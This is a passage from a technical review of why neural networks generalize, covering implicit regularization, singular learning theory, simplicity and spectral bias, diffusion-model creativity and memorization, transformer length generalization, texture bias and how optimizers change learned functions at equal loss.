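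Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested whether generalization requires the randomness of small batches. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10 with the whole training set at every step and reached about the same accuracy as SGD by adding explicit regularization. This included a penalty on the size of the gradient, similar to the hidden term that Smith and colleagues had derived for SGD. The experiment shows that random batches are replaceable, but not that the optimizer is unimportant, because the added regularization imitates part of SGD's bias and full-batch gradient descent has biases of its own, such as the limit on sharpness.

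### Free energy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of volume precise. It describes Bayesian sampling in which weights with a lower loss are more probable but a perfect fit is not compulsory. With n training examples, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its average loss, multiplied by its probability before training. The probability of a whole region of weight space therefore depends on how well its best weights fit and on how many weights fit almost as well. The negative logarithm of this probability, up to a constant, is the region's free energy. For large n it is approximately

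nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and log is the natural logarithm. Sampling favors the region with the lowest free energy.

The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, then w must lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can lie anywhere within ε^(1/4) of zero, which is a wider range when ε is small, so λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. When every weight matters and the loss is quadratic around its minimum, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it is usually smaller, because weights can often change together without changing the function.

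The logarithm appears because sampling with n examples concentrates on weights whose average loss is within about 1/n of the lowest. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

The formula describes a trade-off between fit and simplicity. For example, a complex solution might have a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, while a simpler one has a higher loss of 0.012 but a lower λ of 20.

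| Training examples | Free energy of complex solution | Free energy of simpler solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 |
| 182,000 | 2,426 | 2,426 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 |

With fewer than about 182,000 examples, the simpler solution is favored even though it fits less well. Above that number, its higher loss outweighs its lower λ. If both solutions had the same loss, the one with the lower λ would be favored for any number of examples.

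Dividing the free energy by n gives L + λ(log n)/n, which looks like a loss plus a complexity penalty. It is limited as a hidden term because it ranks regions of weight space for a given data distribution, so it isn't a fixed function of the weights. It also describes Bayesian sampling, and whether SGD follows it is an open question for the reasons given earlier.

Singular learning theory also corrects the popular explanation that networks generalize because gradient descent settles in broad, flat basins of the loss. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that generalization depends on more than the breadth of basins. One difficulty, shown by the examples above, is that a loss of w⁴ and a loss that doesn't depend on w both have zero curvature at w = 0, but their learning coefficients differ.

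### Simple patterns first

Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks to reproduce a sum of waves of different frequencies. The networks learned the low frequencies first, even when all the waves had the same amplitude. This preference is called spectral bias.

In the kernel regime, the error splits into separate components, and each gradient descent step multiplies a component's error by 1 − ηs, where s measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect that component. For typical architectures, s is larger for slow waves than for fast ones. Suppose ηs is 0.1 for a slow wave and 0.001 for a fast one. After 44 steps, the slow wave's error has fallen to 1% of its initial value, while the fast wave's is still at 96%. The fast wave's error takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1%.

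If training continues long enough, the network fits both waves, but spectral bias still affects its output between the training points. In the kernel regime, training ends at the perfect fit that changes the weights least, and fast waves require larger changes. The network's output therefore varies slowly between those points unless fitting the data requires faster variation.

Networks trained on pictures or text also learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Refinetti and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers first rely on simple statistics, such as the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later on more complicated patterns. Belrose and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial pictures that match a class of real pictures only in these simple statistics. Partway through training, networks assigned many of these pictures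 to the matching class. With more training they stopped doing so, because they had come to rely on other patterns. Language models likewise learned the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens before longer patterns.

In those experiments, the networks learned simple patterns first and more complex ones later. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases in which networks continued to rely on the simple pattern alone. They built data sets with two features that each predict the class perfectly. A single threshold on the simple feature separates the classes, while the complex feature requires several because the classes alternate along it. The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling the complex feature left their accuracy unchanged, and scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

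Shah and colleagues found the same behavior with images. They joined each handwritten digit to a CIFAR10 picture, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck. Standard image classifiers learned to use the digit, the simpler feature, and ignored the vehicle. A small change to the digit could therefore reverse the answer, even though the vehicle still indicated the right class. In another experiment, the networks preferred the simple feature even though it was less reliable than the complex one, which lowered their accuracy on new examples from the same distribution.

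The loss function helps explain why learning stops at the simple feature. As in the maximum-margin argument, examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little to the gradient. Once the simple feature has raised the correct answer's lead from 0 to 5 on every example, the gradient for learning the complex feature is about 75 times weaker. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call this gradient starvation.

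A feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere is called a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that for problems as hard as object recognition, a simple solution is probably a shortcut, even if it works on test images from the same source. The paper looks for shortcuts by checking whether a very small network can solve the task. If it can, the data probably contain one. The preference for simplicity that helps networks generalize to similar examples can therefore make them fail out of distribution.

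### Measures of simplicity

The experiments above measure simplicity by program length, compressibility, frequency, the number of cuts and the learning coefficient. These measures often agree but can disagree, as three functions of a number x illustrate: a zigzag, a step and an uneven ramp. All three are constant below 0 and above 1. The zigzag has ten equal teeth, each 0.1 wide and 0.1 high. The step rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55. The uneven ramp rises in 50 short segments, and a coin toss sets each segment's slope to 0.4 or 0.6.

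| Function | Description length | Frequency (number of peaks) | Sensitivity (steepest slope) | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | one short sentence | 10 | 2 | 80 |
| Step | one short sentence | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Uneven ramp | about 50 bits longer | 0 | 0.6 | about 6 |

The norm column gives the smallest L2 penalty (½ times the sum of squared weights, excluding offsets) with which a network with one hidden ReLU layer can produce the function. Each neuron adds one bend to the graph, and the size of the bend is the product of the neuron's input and output weights. By the earlier argument about ab, a bend of size 4 adds at least 4 to the penalty. The smallest total penalty is the sum of the bend sizes.

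The uneven ramp has the longest description but is the simplest function by slope and by norm. The step has the steepest slope of the three, but its norm is a quarter of the zigzag's. The claim that a network prefers "the simpler function" therefore implies different preferences among these functions depending on how simplicity is measured.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on the functions of seven inputs, including compressibility, the length of the shortest logical expression and sensitivity to changes in the input. All of them correlated with the probability P(f) and with each other, but they differed in which regularities they captured. Which measure best captures the regularities of real problems is still an open question.

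In *Scheming AIs*, which is partly about whether training favors simple goals, Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity, the length of a program that would do the same thing as the network and the number of weights the network uses to do it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and it is unclear when the choice of language matters. He warns against a third usage, in which "simple" just means "probable before training". Random networks would then tend to be simple by definition, so the claim that they do can't help anyone predict which function a network will learn.

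## What the architecture favours

An architecture can make a function impossible to compute or just hard for training to find. The single neuron with two inputs can never compute "exactly one input is 1". It can compute "both inputs are 1", but seldom does with random weights. We can rule out an impossible function for any optimizer and any amount of training, but one that is only hard to find may still appear when the designers train for longer, change the data or present the task differently.

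### Image generators and copying

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. To train one, designers take a picture φ, shrink its pixel values and add random noise ε:

x = √a·φ + √(1 − a)·ε

The number a ranges from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). The network receives x and a, and training minimizes the squared difference between its output and the clean picture. To generate a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and uses the network's output to remove the noise a little at a time.

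We can write down the perfect minimizer of this loss. Several training pictures could have produced the same x, and the output with the lowest expected error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is:

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − √a·φᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a))

Suppose the squared distances from x to two training pictures (after shrinking) are 4 and 6. At these distances, the nearer picture has 88% of the weight when the noise variance 1 − a is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when it is 0.1. Each step also moves x towards the nearer picture, which increases that picture's weight. The process therefore ends at a single training picture, and a network that minimized its loss perfectly could generate only copies of its training pictures.

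Unlike the two-weight network's objective, the objective used to train diffusion models has a single best function. A model that learned this function would only copy its training images, but trained diffusion models mostly produce new pictures and only sometimes copy.

### Locality and equivariance

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes the new images these models generate to two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of input pixels around it. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters at every position.

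They derived the function with the lowest loss among all functions that have both properties. Such a function must give the same output whenever it receives the same patch, wherever the patch lies. The best output is again an average of the possible correct answers, but the function can no longer compare x with whole training pictures. It can only compare the patch around a pixel with training patches of the same size. The best output for that pixel is

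Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖P − √a·Qⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a))

Here P is the patch of x around the pixel, the Qⱼ are all the patches of that size in the training pictures, and cⱼ is the central pixel of Qⱼ.

Each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant pixels can approach different training pictures, producing a mosaic of training patches. Locality lets the function combine patches from different pictures, and equivariance lets it move them from their original positions. With equivariance alone, it could generate only shifted copies of training pictures.

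Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black picture and one white picture. The perfect minimizer can generate only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the local function generates pictures in which every pixel is black or white and matches the majority color of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick meet this condition. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, there are about 4.9 million ways to arrange such stripes.

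Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so a patch near the edge contains some of these zeros, which indicate its position. Kamb and Ganguli allow for this by matching such a patch only with training patches that have zeros in the same places.

### Predicting individual pictures

The resulting model needs no training, but its patch size has to be set. Kamb and Ganguli had no way to derive the size, so they measured it in trained networks. For each step of noise removal, they chose the size that brought the model's output closest to the network's. The patches were large at first and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the last steps.

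They tested the model on two kinds of convolutional network. Each output pixel can depend on at most 17 × 17 input pixels in the ResNet, and on the whole 32 × 32 picture in the U-Net. They gave the model and each network the same 100 noise patterns and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², which is 1 when two pictures agree perfectly. CelebA is a collection of photographs of faces.

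| Network | Training pictures | Perfect minimizer | Local only | Local and equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Handwritten digits | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | CIFAR10 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net | Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| U-Net | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| U-Net | CIFAR10 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
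| U-Net | CelebA | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The model also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many the rest already contains.

Equivariance made the prediction worse only for the U-Net trained on CelebA. The U-Net can use the whole picture, including its edges, so it can compute where each pixel is. This helps with CelebA because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph.

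Changing the architecture changed the pictures as the model predicted. When Kamb and Ganguli trained a ResNet with wrap-around edges on digits, both its pictures and the model's looked more like textures than digits. The r² with the ResNet's pictures was 0.77 for the full model, 0.36 for the model without equivariance and 0.15 for the perfect minimizer.

The agreement between the networks and the model depends partly on the number of denoising steps. The networks used 150 steps, while the model used 20. When the networks also used 20, agreement fell in most cases, for example from 0.90 to 0.82 for the U-Net on CIFAR10. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

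Fitting the patch sizes to each trained network also makes the result less of a prediction. However, one patch size per step is far too little information to determine the 3,072 pixel values in each of 100 color pictures, so the fitting cannot account for most of the agreement. Kamb and Ganguli also tested a U-Net with attention layers, which are not local, and reused the patch sizes from the ResNet. On CIFAR10 the model reached an r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect minimizer. The attention network often produced a recognizable object where the model produced only a similar patchwork. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on this work and calls it a potential mechanism.

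### Locality from the data

Patches of 3 × 3 pixels are much smaller than either architecture requires. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the small patches come from the training images rather than from convolution.

The argument starts with the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. The filter splits a picture into patterns that vary independently across the training set, called principal components. It multiplies each pattern by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is the pattern's variance in the training pictures and σ² is the noise variance. Patterns much stronger than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones nearly disappear.

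Two neighboring pixels show how this produces locality. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The pattern in which they rise together then has variance 1.9, and the pattern in which they move in opposite directions has variance 0.1. If the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates the left pixel as 0.37 times its noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbor's. If the noise variance is 0.01, these factors are 0.95 and 0.04. The filter uses the neighbor mainly when noise hides the pixel's own value, so the useful patch shrinks as the noise falls, even though the calculation involves no convolution.

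Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly an output pixel of a trained network depends on each input pixel. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar local patterns of dependence, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. The transformer's attention layers can connect any two parts of a picture, so its architecture does not impose locality. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the U-Net's patterns were not local. An output pixel near one eye, for example, depended on pixels around the other eye.

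Another experiment kept the architecture but changed the data. A new U-Net was trained on CIFAR10 pictures, each with a faint letter W added in a random color. Once the noise was weak enough for the W to stand out, the network's output depended on a W-shaped set of pixels. This is strong evidence that the data can determine which pixels a U-Net uses.

They then built their own model by replacing the fitted patches with the pixels that the Wiener filter relies on. They also dropped equivariance, which had not improved the results. The first version of their paper gives these average r² values for agreement with a trained U-Net:

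| Prediction | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect minimizer | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's model | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' model | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with a different seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's model scored much lower here than in their own tests, but the figures are not directly comparable because the two papers used different U-Nets, different numbers of steps and different summaries of r² (averages here, medians in theirs). A second U-Net (last row) predicts the first far better than any of the formulas does, especially on digits, and that gap remains to be explained.

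Separately trained diffusion models tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* reports that a linear Gaussian model using only the data's averages and correlations can predict this tendency, which also suggests that data statistics play a role.

The data cannot be the whole explanation, because the perfect minimizer depends on the same training pictures and only copies them. The Wiener filter avoids copying because it is linear, but a U-Net is not limited to linear functions. Lukoianov and colleagues point out that when there is little noise, all the training inputs lie close to training pictures, so a new picture with slight noise falls in a region that training hardly ever samples. In practice the loss barely constrains what the network does there, so the network's inductive bias still matters. In the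 later version of their paper, they conclude that an architecture's main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

### The time it takes to copy

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the same network can generate new pictures early in training and copies of its training pictures later. They trained U-Nets with about 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale CelebA faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

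The quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network began to copy training pictures after about 300 steps per picture, or about 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures and about three million with 10,000. Developers who stop training after the quality levels off but before copying starts get good new faces, and this interval grows with the size of the training set. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying starts before the quality levels off.

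Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay still grew in proportion to the number of pictures when they used the whole training set at every step, so that every picture appeared equally often. They ran this test because a larger set otherwise shows each picture less often in a given number of steps, which might have explained the delay.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute networks' tendency to generalize before they copy training pictures to spectral bias. At low noise, the perfect minimizer changes abruptly wherever the nearest training picture changes, so networks first learn a smoother function that depends little on the particular training pictures. They confirmed this account mathematically in a simpler network whose first layer stays fixed. Its learning speeds fall into two groups, a fast one that produces generalization and a slow one that produces copying.

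These U-Nets can therefore express the copying function, but they take a long time to learn it. The architecture prevents copying only when the training set is so large that the network has too few weights to represent the perfect minimizer. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, by contrast, cannot compare whole pictures as the perfect minimizer does, however long it is trained.

The experiments used SGD, but most developers train diffusion models with Adam. On artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps. Predicting what a diffusion model will generate therefore requires considering the optimizer and training length as well as the architecture and the correlations in the data.

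### Parity and other sensitive functions

Transformers also fail to learn some functions they can express. The best-known example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A function's sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip would change its output, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, parity has a sensitivity of 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer, while a function that outputs the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

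As *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts, Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer, in which each attention step reads only one position, cannot compute parity for every input length. Two years later, Chiang and Cholak found that layer normalization makes parity possible in principle, but transformers consistently struggled to learn it on long inputs.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty through the shape of the loss. Ordinary attention takes weighted averages over positions. In a string of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes a plain average by only 0.001. The rest of the network has to magnify this difference to change the answer, which also magnifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must lie in a very sharp minimum. The limit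 on sharpness at the edge of stability suggests one reason gradient descent would not settle there.

If this explanation is right, breaking the task into less sensitive steps should help. If the model writes down the parity so far after each bit, each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit, however long the string is. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that writing out these steps greatly reduces the sharpness. It also identifies multiplication and finding the median as tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

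### Inputs longer than those in training

A transformer that learns a task on short inputs may fail on longer ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict when this will happen. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language with no loops or branches, whose operations correspond to things transformer layers can easily do. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to succeed on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

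Their experiments agreed with the conjecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a sequence of distinct items among the tasks on which transformers generalized to longer inputs. They did not generalize easily on addition, parity or copying a sequence with repeated items, which had no known RASP-L program. To copy distinct items such as A B C, a program can find the last item it wrote in the original and output the next one. In A B A C, this rule is ambiguous after an A, because B follows one A and C follows the other.

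Zhou and colleagues also rewrote parity and addition in forms that suit RASP-L programs, and transformers trained from scratch on these forms then performed both tasks on much longer inputs than they had seen in training. This supports the conjecture more strongly than the list of tasks does, because they used the conjecture to decide what to change. They also tested it against a rival theory, that a network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, and describe a case in which only the RASP-L conjecture correctly predicts what transformers learn.

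The conjecture is weaker when it predicts failure, since a program may exist that nobody has found. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) addresses this with a related language, C-RASP, in which some tasks provably have no program. Huang and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized learner, which *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) summarizes. From all the transformers that give the right answers on inputs up to half the maximum length, the learner selects the one with the lowest value of a regularizer that favors simpler and smaller transformers. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the selected transformer will also be right on the longer inputs once the maximum length is large enough.

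This regularizer is a hidden term in the objective, but Huang and colleagues assume it rather than derive it from SGD, so only experiments can show whether real training behaves the same way. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that transformers trained with SGD did generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have C-RASP programs. Transformers can also express tasks without such programs, but they need larger networks or weights as the inputs grow. A preference for simpler solutions would then make training settle on one that works only for short inputs.

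The theory predicts success more reliably than failure. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) says only that tasks outside C-RASP "tend to fail" at longer lengths. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, but notes that no procedure can calculate in general how long the training inputs must be. We may therefore know that a transformer will eventually generalize to longer inputs without knowing what training length it needs.

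Changing the architecture can also reduce the difficulty. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs. The resulting networks generalized to longer inputs on parity, addition and copying better than the standard methods tested. This suggests that the fixed number of layers in an ordinary transformer is part of the obstacle.

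### Shape and texture

Predictions about which features an image classifier will use have been less stable. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on ImageNet tended to group objects by shape rather than by colour, as people do, when they had to recognise a new category from a single example.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shown a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant" and 26.4% to "indri", a kind of lemur. "Cat" was not among its three most likely answers. People mostly judged such pictures by shape.

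The two findings are compatible, because a network can prefer texture to shape and shape to color. But someone who concluded in 2017 that convolutional networks recognize objects by shape would have wrongly predicted that they would classify the elephant-skinned cat as a cat.

The texture preference comes largely from the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the network learned to rely on shape. The architecture can therefore learn either strategy. Locality alone doesn't explain the preference, even though a small patch can contain a texture but not a whole outline.

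Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the architecture and the training objective each had a small effect on a network's preference for texture. Data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to pictures during training, had a much larger effect. Distorting the colors, blurring the pictures and adding noise made networks rely more on shape. So did less severe cropping, probably because a tight crop removes much of an object's outline but leaves its texture. Designers can still influence the preference through the architecture, as *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) does by changing max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighborhood, so that they compare values from farther apart.

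Even the architecture and the data together do not determine how strong such a preference will be. Ritter and colleagues found that the preference for shape over color varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, although all the networks classified pictures about equally well. The preference also fluctuated during training.

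## Networks with the same loss that behave differently

Ritter and colleagues' comparison is one of many experiments that keep the objective and the data fixed and change one other thing, such as the optimizer or the random seed. If the networks reach the same loss but behave differently, the objective cannot explain the difference. We can predict such a difference from the training set-up only if it recurs from run to run. The best experiments therefore compare the effect of changing the optimizer with the effect of retraining with a different seed.

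### Changing the optimizer

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) describes a classification problem that gradient descent solves and Adam does not. Each example is labeled +1 or −1. Its first input equals its label, and its next two inputs are always 1. The remaining inputs are markers, each of which occurs in only one example. An example has one marker if its label is +1 and five if it is −1. Only the first input helps to classify new examples, because their markers never appeared in training.

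A linear model can fit the training labels perfectly in many ways. If most training examples are positive and the weights start at zero, Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp all end with weights of equal size, as sign descent would. The first three weights are each 1/4, so a new positive example scores 3/4 and a new negative one scores 1/4. Both scores are positive, so the model labels every new example +1. Gradient descent instead finds the fit with the smallest L2 norm. With six positive and four negative training examples, its first weight is 0.76 and the next two are 0.09 each. New positive examples score 0.93 and new negative ones score −0.58, so the model classifies all of them correctly.

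Wilson and colleagues also found differences in real networks. On CIFAR10, a convolutional network's test error was 7.65% with SGD and 9.60% with RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. The gap is systematic, since the standard deviation over five runs was below 0.2 points for both. However, SGD also reached a lower training error, so the networks did not have equal loss. A sentence parser gives clearer evidence, because Adam had one of the best results on the training sentences and the worst on new ones. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, since AdamW has lowered Adam's test error on small images.

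Optimizers can also affect how much a network forgets. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. Their main example is Shampoo, which rescales the gradient before each step. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, but Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others.

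In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. In each of ten trials, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo had the best final average accuracy on the three versions because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. In another experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time, beginning with 0 and 1. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

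Pascanu and colleagues propose that SGD and Adam move the weights more than necessary, which spreads what the network learns for each task over more of its weights and lets later tasks disturb it. In the experiment with shuffled pixels, the hidden layers of the Shampoo networks had a lower effective rank. This fits their explanation but does not show that the lower rank reduced the forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments.

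Pascanu and colleagues also propose an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and developers can delete many of them with little effect on performance. An earlier method, Power-propagation, achieved this by changing how the network computes its weights from the trained parameters, so the same bias can come from either the optimizer or the parametrization. Pascanu and colleagues argue that no standard penalty reproduces this bias exactly. For the reason Li and colleagues gave, a matching penalty does exist for a linear model trained with very small steps, but it depends on the starting weights.

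### Equal errors in financial forecasts

The networks in the forgetting experiments ended with different accuracies. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied a task on which the optimizers reach nearly equal error. The networks use a share's past price fluctuations to predict how much its price will fluctuate the next day. Cortesi and colleagues trained each of the twelve combinations of four architectures and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) with 13 seeds. On 564,795 new observations, the difference in average error was statistically significant in only 7 of the 66 comparisons between combinations.

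Two networks can have the same error but make different predictions. If the correct answer is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 are both off by 1 but differ from each other by 2. So Cortesi and colleagues measured the typical difference between two networks' predictions for the same observations. The table gives their results for Adam and Muon, in standardized units. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

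| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One Adam run and one Muon run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| Convolutional | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| LSTM | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.055 |

In the first three architectures, switching between Adam and Muon changed the predictions more than rerunning either optimizer did. In the transformer, the extra difference was too small to distinguish reliably from the effect of the seed.

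These runs had different starting weights, which can hide an optimizer's effect, so Cortesi and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical starting weights and batches. The 12 new comparisons included SGD. In 11 of them, the predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those of repeated runs. The exception was again Adam and Muon in the transformer. Relative to the typical forecast error, the predictions differed by 5% to 17%, but the sizes of the networks' errors differed by less than 0.7%.

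When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, the differences also affected the amount of trading, which varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before costs.

The learning rate and weight decay were tuned separately for each combination, so those settings may explain part of the difference between optimizers. Share prices are very noisy, and a simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks. Many functions can fit such data about equally well, so the effect may be smaller for images or text.

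In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of Adam's update rule. They replaced the rule's square root with other powers and compared networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. In artificial tasks, most effects of the learning rate disappeared, but the power still changed how training distributed its updates among the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a higher power lowered the loss on most pictures but could raise it on the hardest ones. However, D'Angelo and colleagues found that the learning rate can still matter at equal loss in image classifiers.

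### Language models with equal loss

Two language models can have the same loss on new text and still differ in how useful their internal features are for other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with text generated from known rules, which let them calculate the true probability of every token and therefore the lowest possible loss. The models learned to predict a hidden token from the rest of its sentence. All models that reach the lowest possible loss output the true probabilities, so they make the same predictions on this text.

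To compare the models' features, Liu and colleagues froze each model and trained a new linear layer on its internal activity to classify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The table compares two 235-million-weight transformers with a hypothetical "lookup table", a model whose internal features are the correct probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
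|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model was trained with an extra objective meant to worsen its features without raising the pretraining loss, so the comparison does not hold the whole objective fixed. It shows that there are weights with worse features and almost the same loss, and that ordinary training does not end at them.

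Two other comparisons used the ordinary objective. Accuracy on the new tasks kept rising when training continued after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of text. A larger model could compute the same function as a smaller one if its spare weights were zero, so this advantage also depends on which solution training reaches.

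Liu and colleagues attribute the better features to flatness. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, while sharpness is only the largest of them. Text is partly unpredictable, so individual batches still produce gradients at the lowest possible loss and SGD keeps moving. At that point, the variance of these gradients in any direction is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the weights θ then drift towards flatter solutions:

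dθ/dt = −(1/4B) ∇_Γ Tr(H)

Here B is the batch size, Tr(H) is the trace of H, and ∇_Γ is the gradient along the set of solutions with the lowest loss. One unit of time is 1/η² steps, so halving the learning rate η quadruples the number of steps needed for the same drift. The trace acts as a hidden term in the objective that ranks solutions with equal loss, although its value depends on the text as well as the weights.

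The theorem applies to SGD with very small steps and assumes that the solutions form a smooth surface. The transformers were trained with AdamW, but their measured traces still agreed with the theory. On a third task, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Across model sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

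Liu and colleagues proved that flatness produces useful features, but their proof covers only a very simple language in which each sentence contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A one-layer transformer can restore a hidden bracket with two neurons that compare the two counts. It can also use many random neurons whose contributions partly cancel. The cancellation increases the curvature, so the two-neuron solution is the flattest, and its features also work for counting brackets in arbitrary sequences.

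For the other kinds of text, the link between flatness and useful features is only a correlation. Real text is too complex for models to reach the lowest possible loss. Still, in Han and colleagues' pretraining experiments, stronger weight decay slightly worsened the pretraining loss but improved performance after further training, which suggests that the general problem also affects realistic models.

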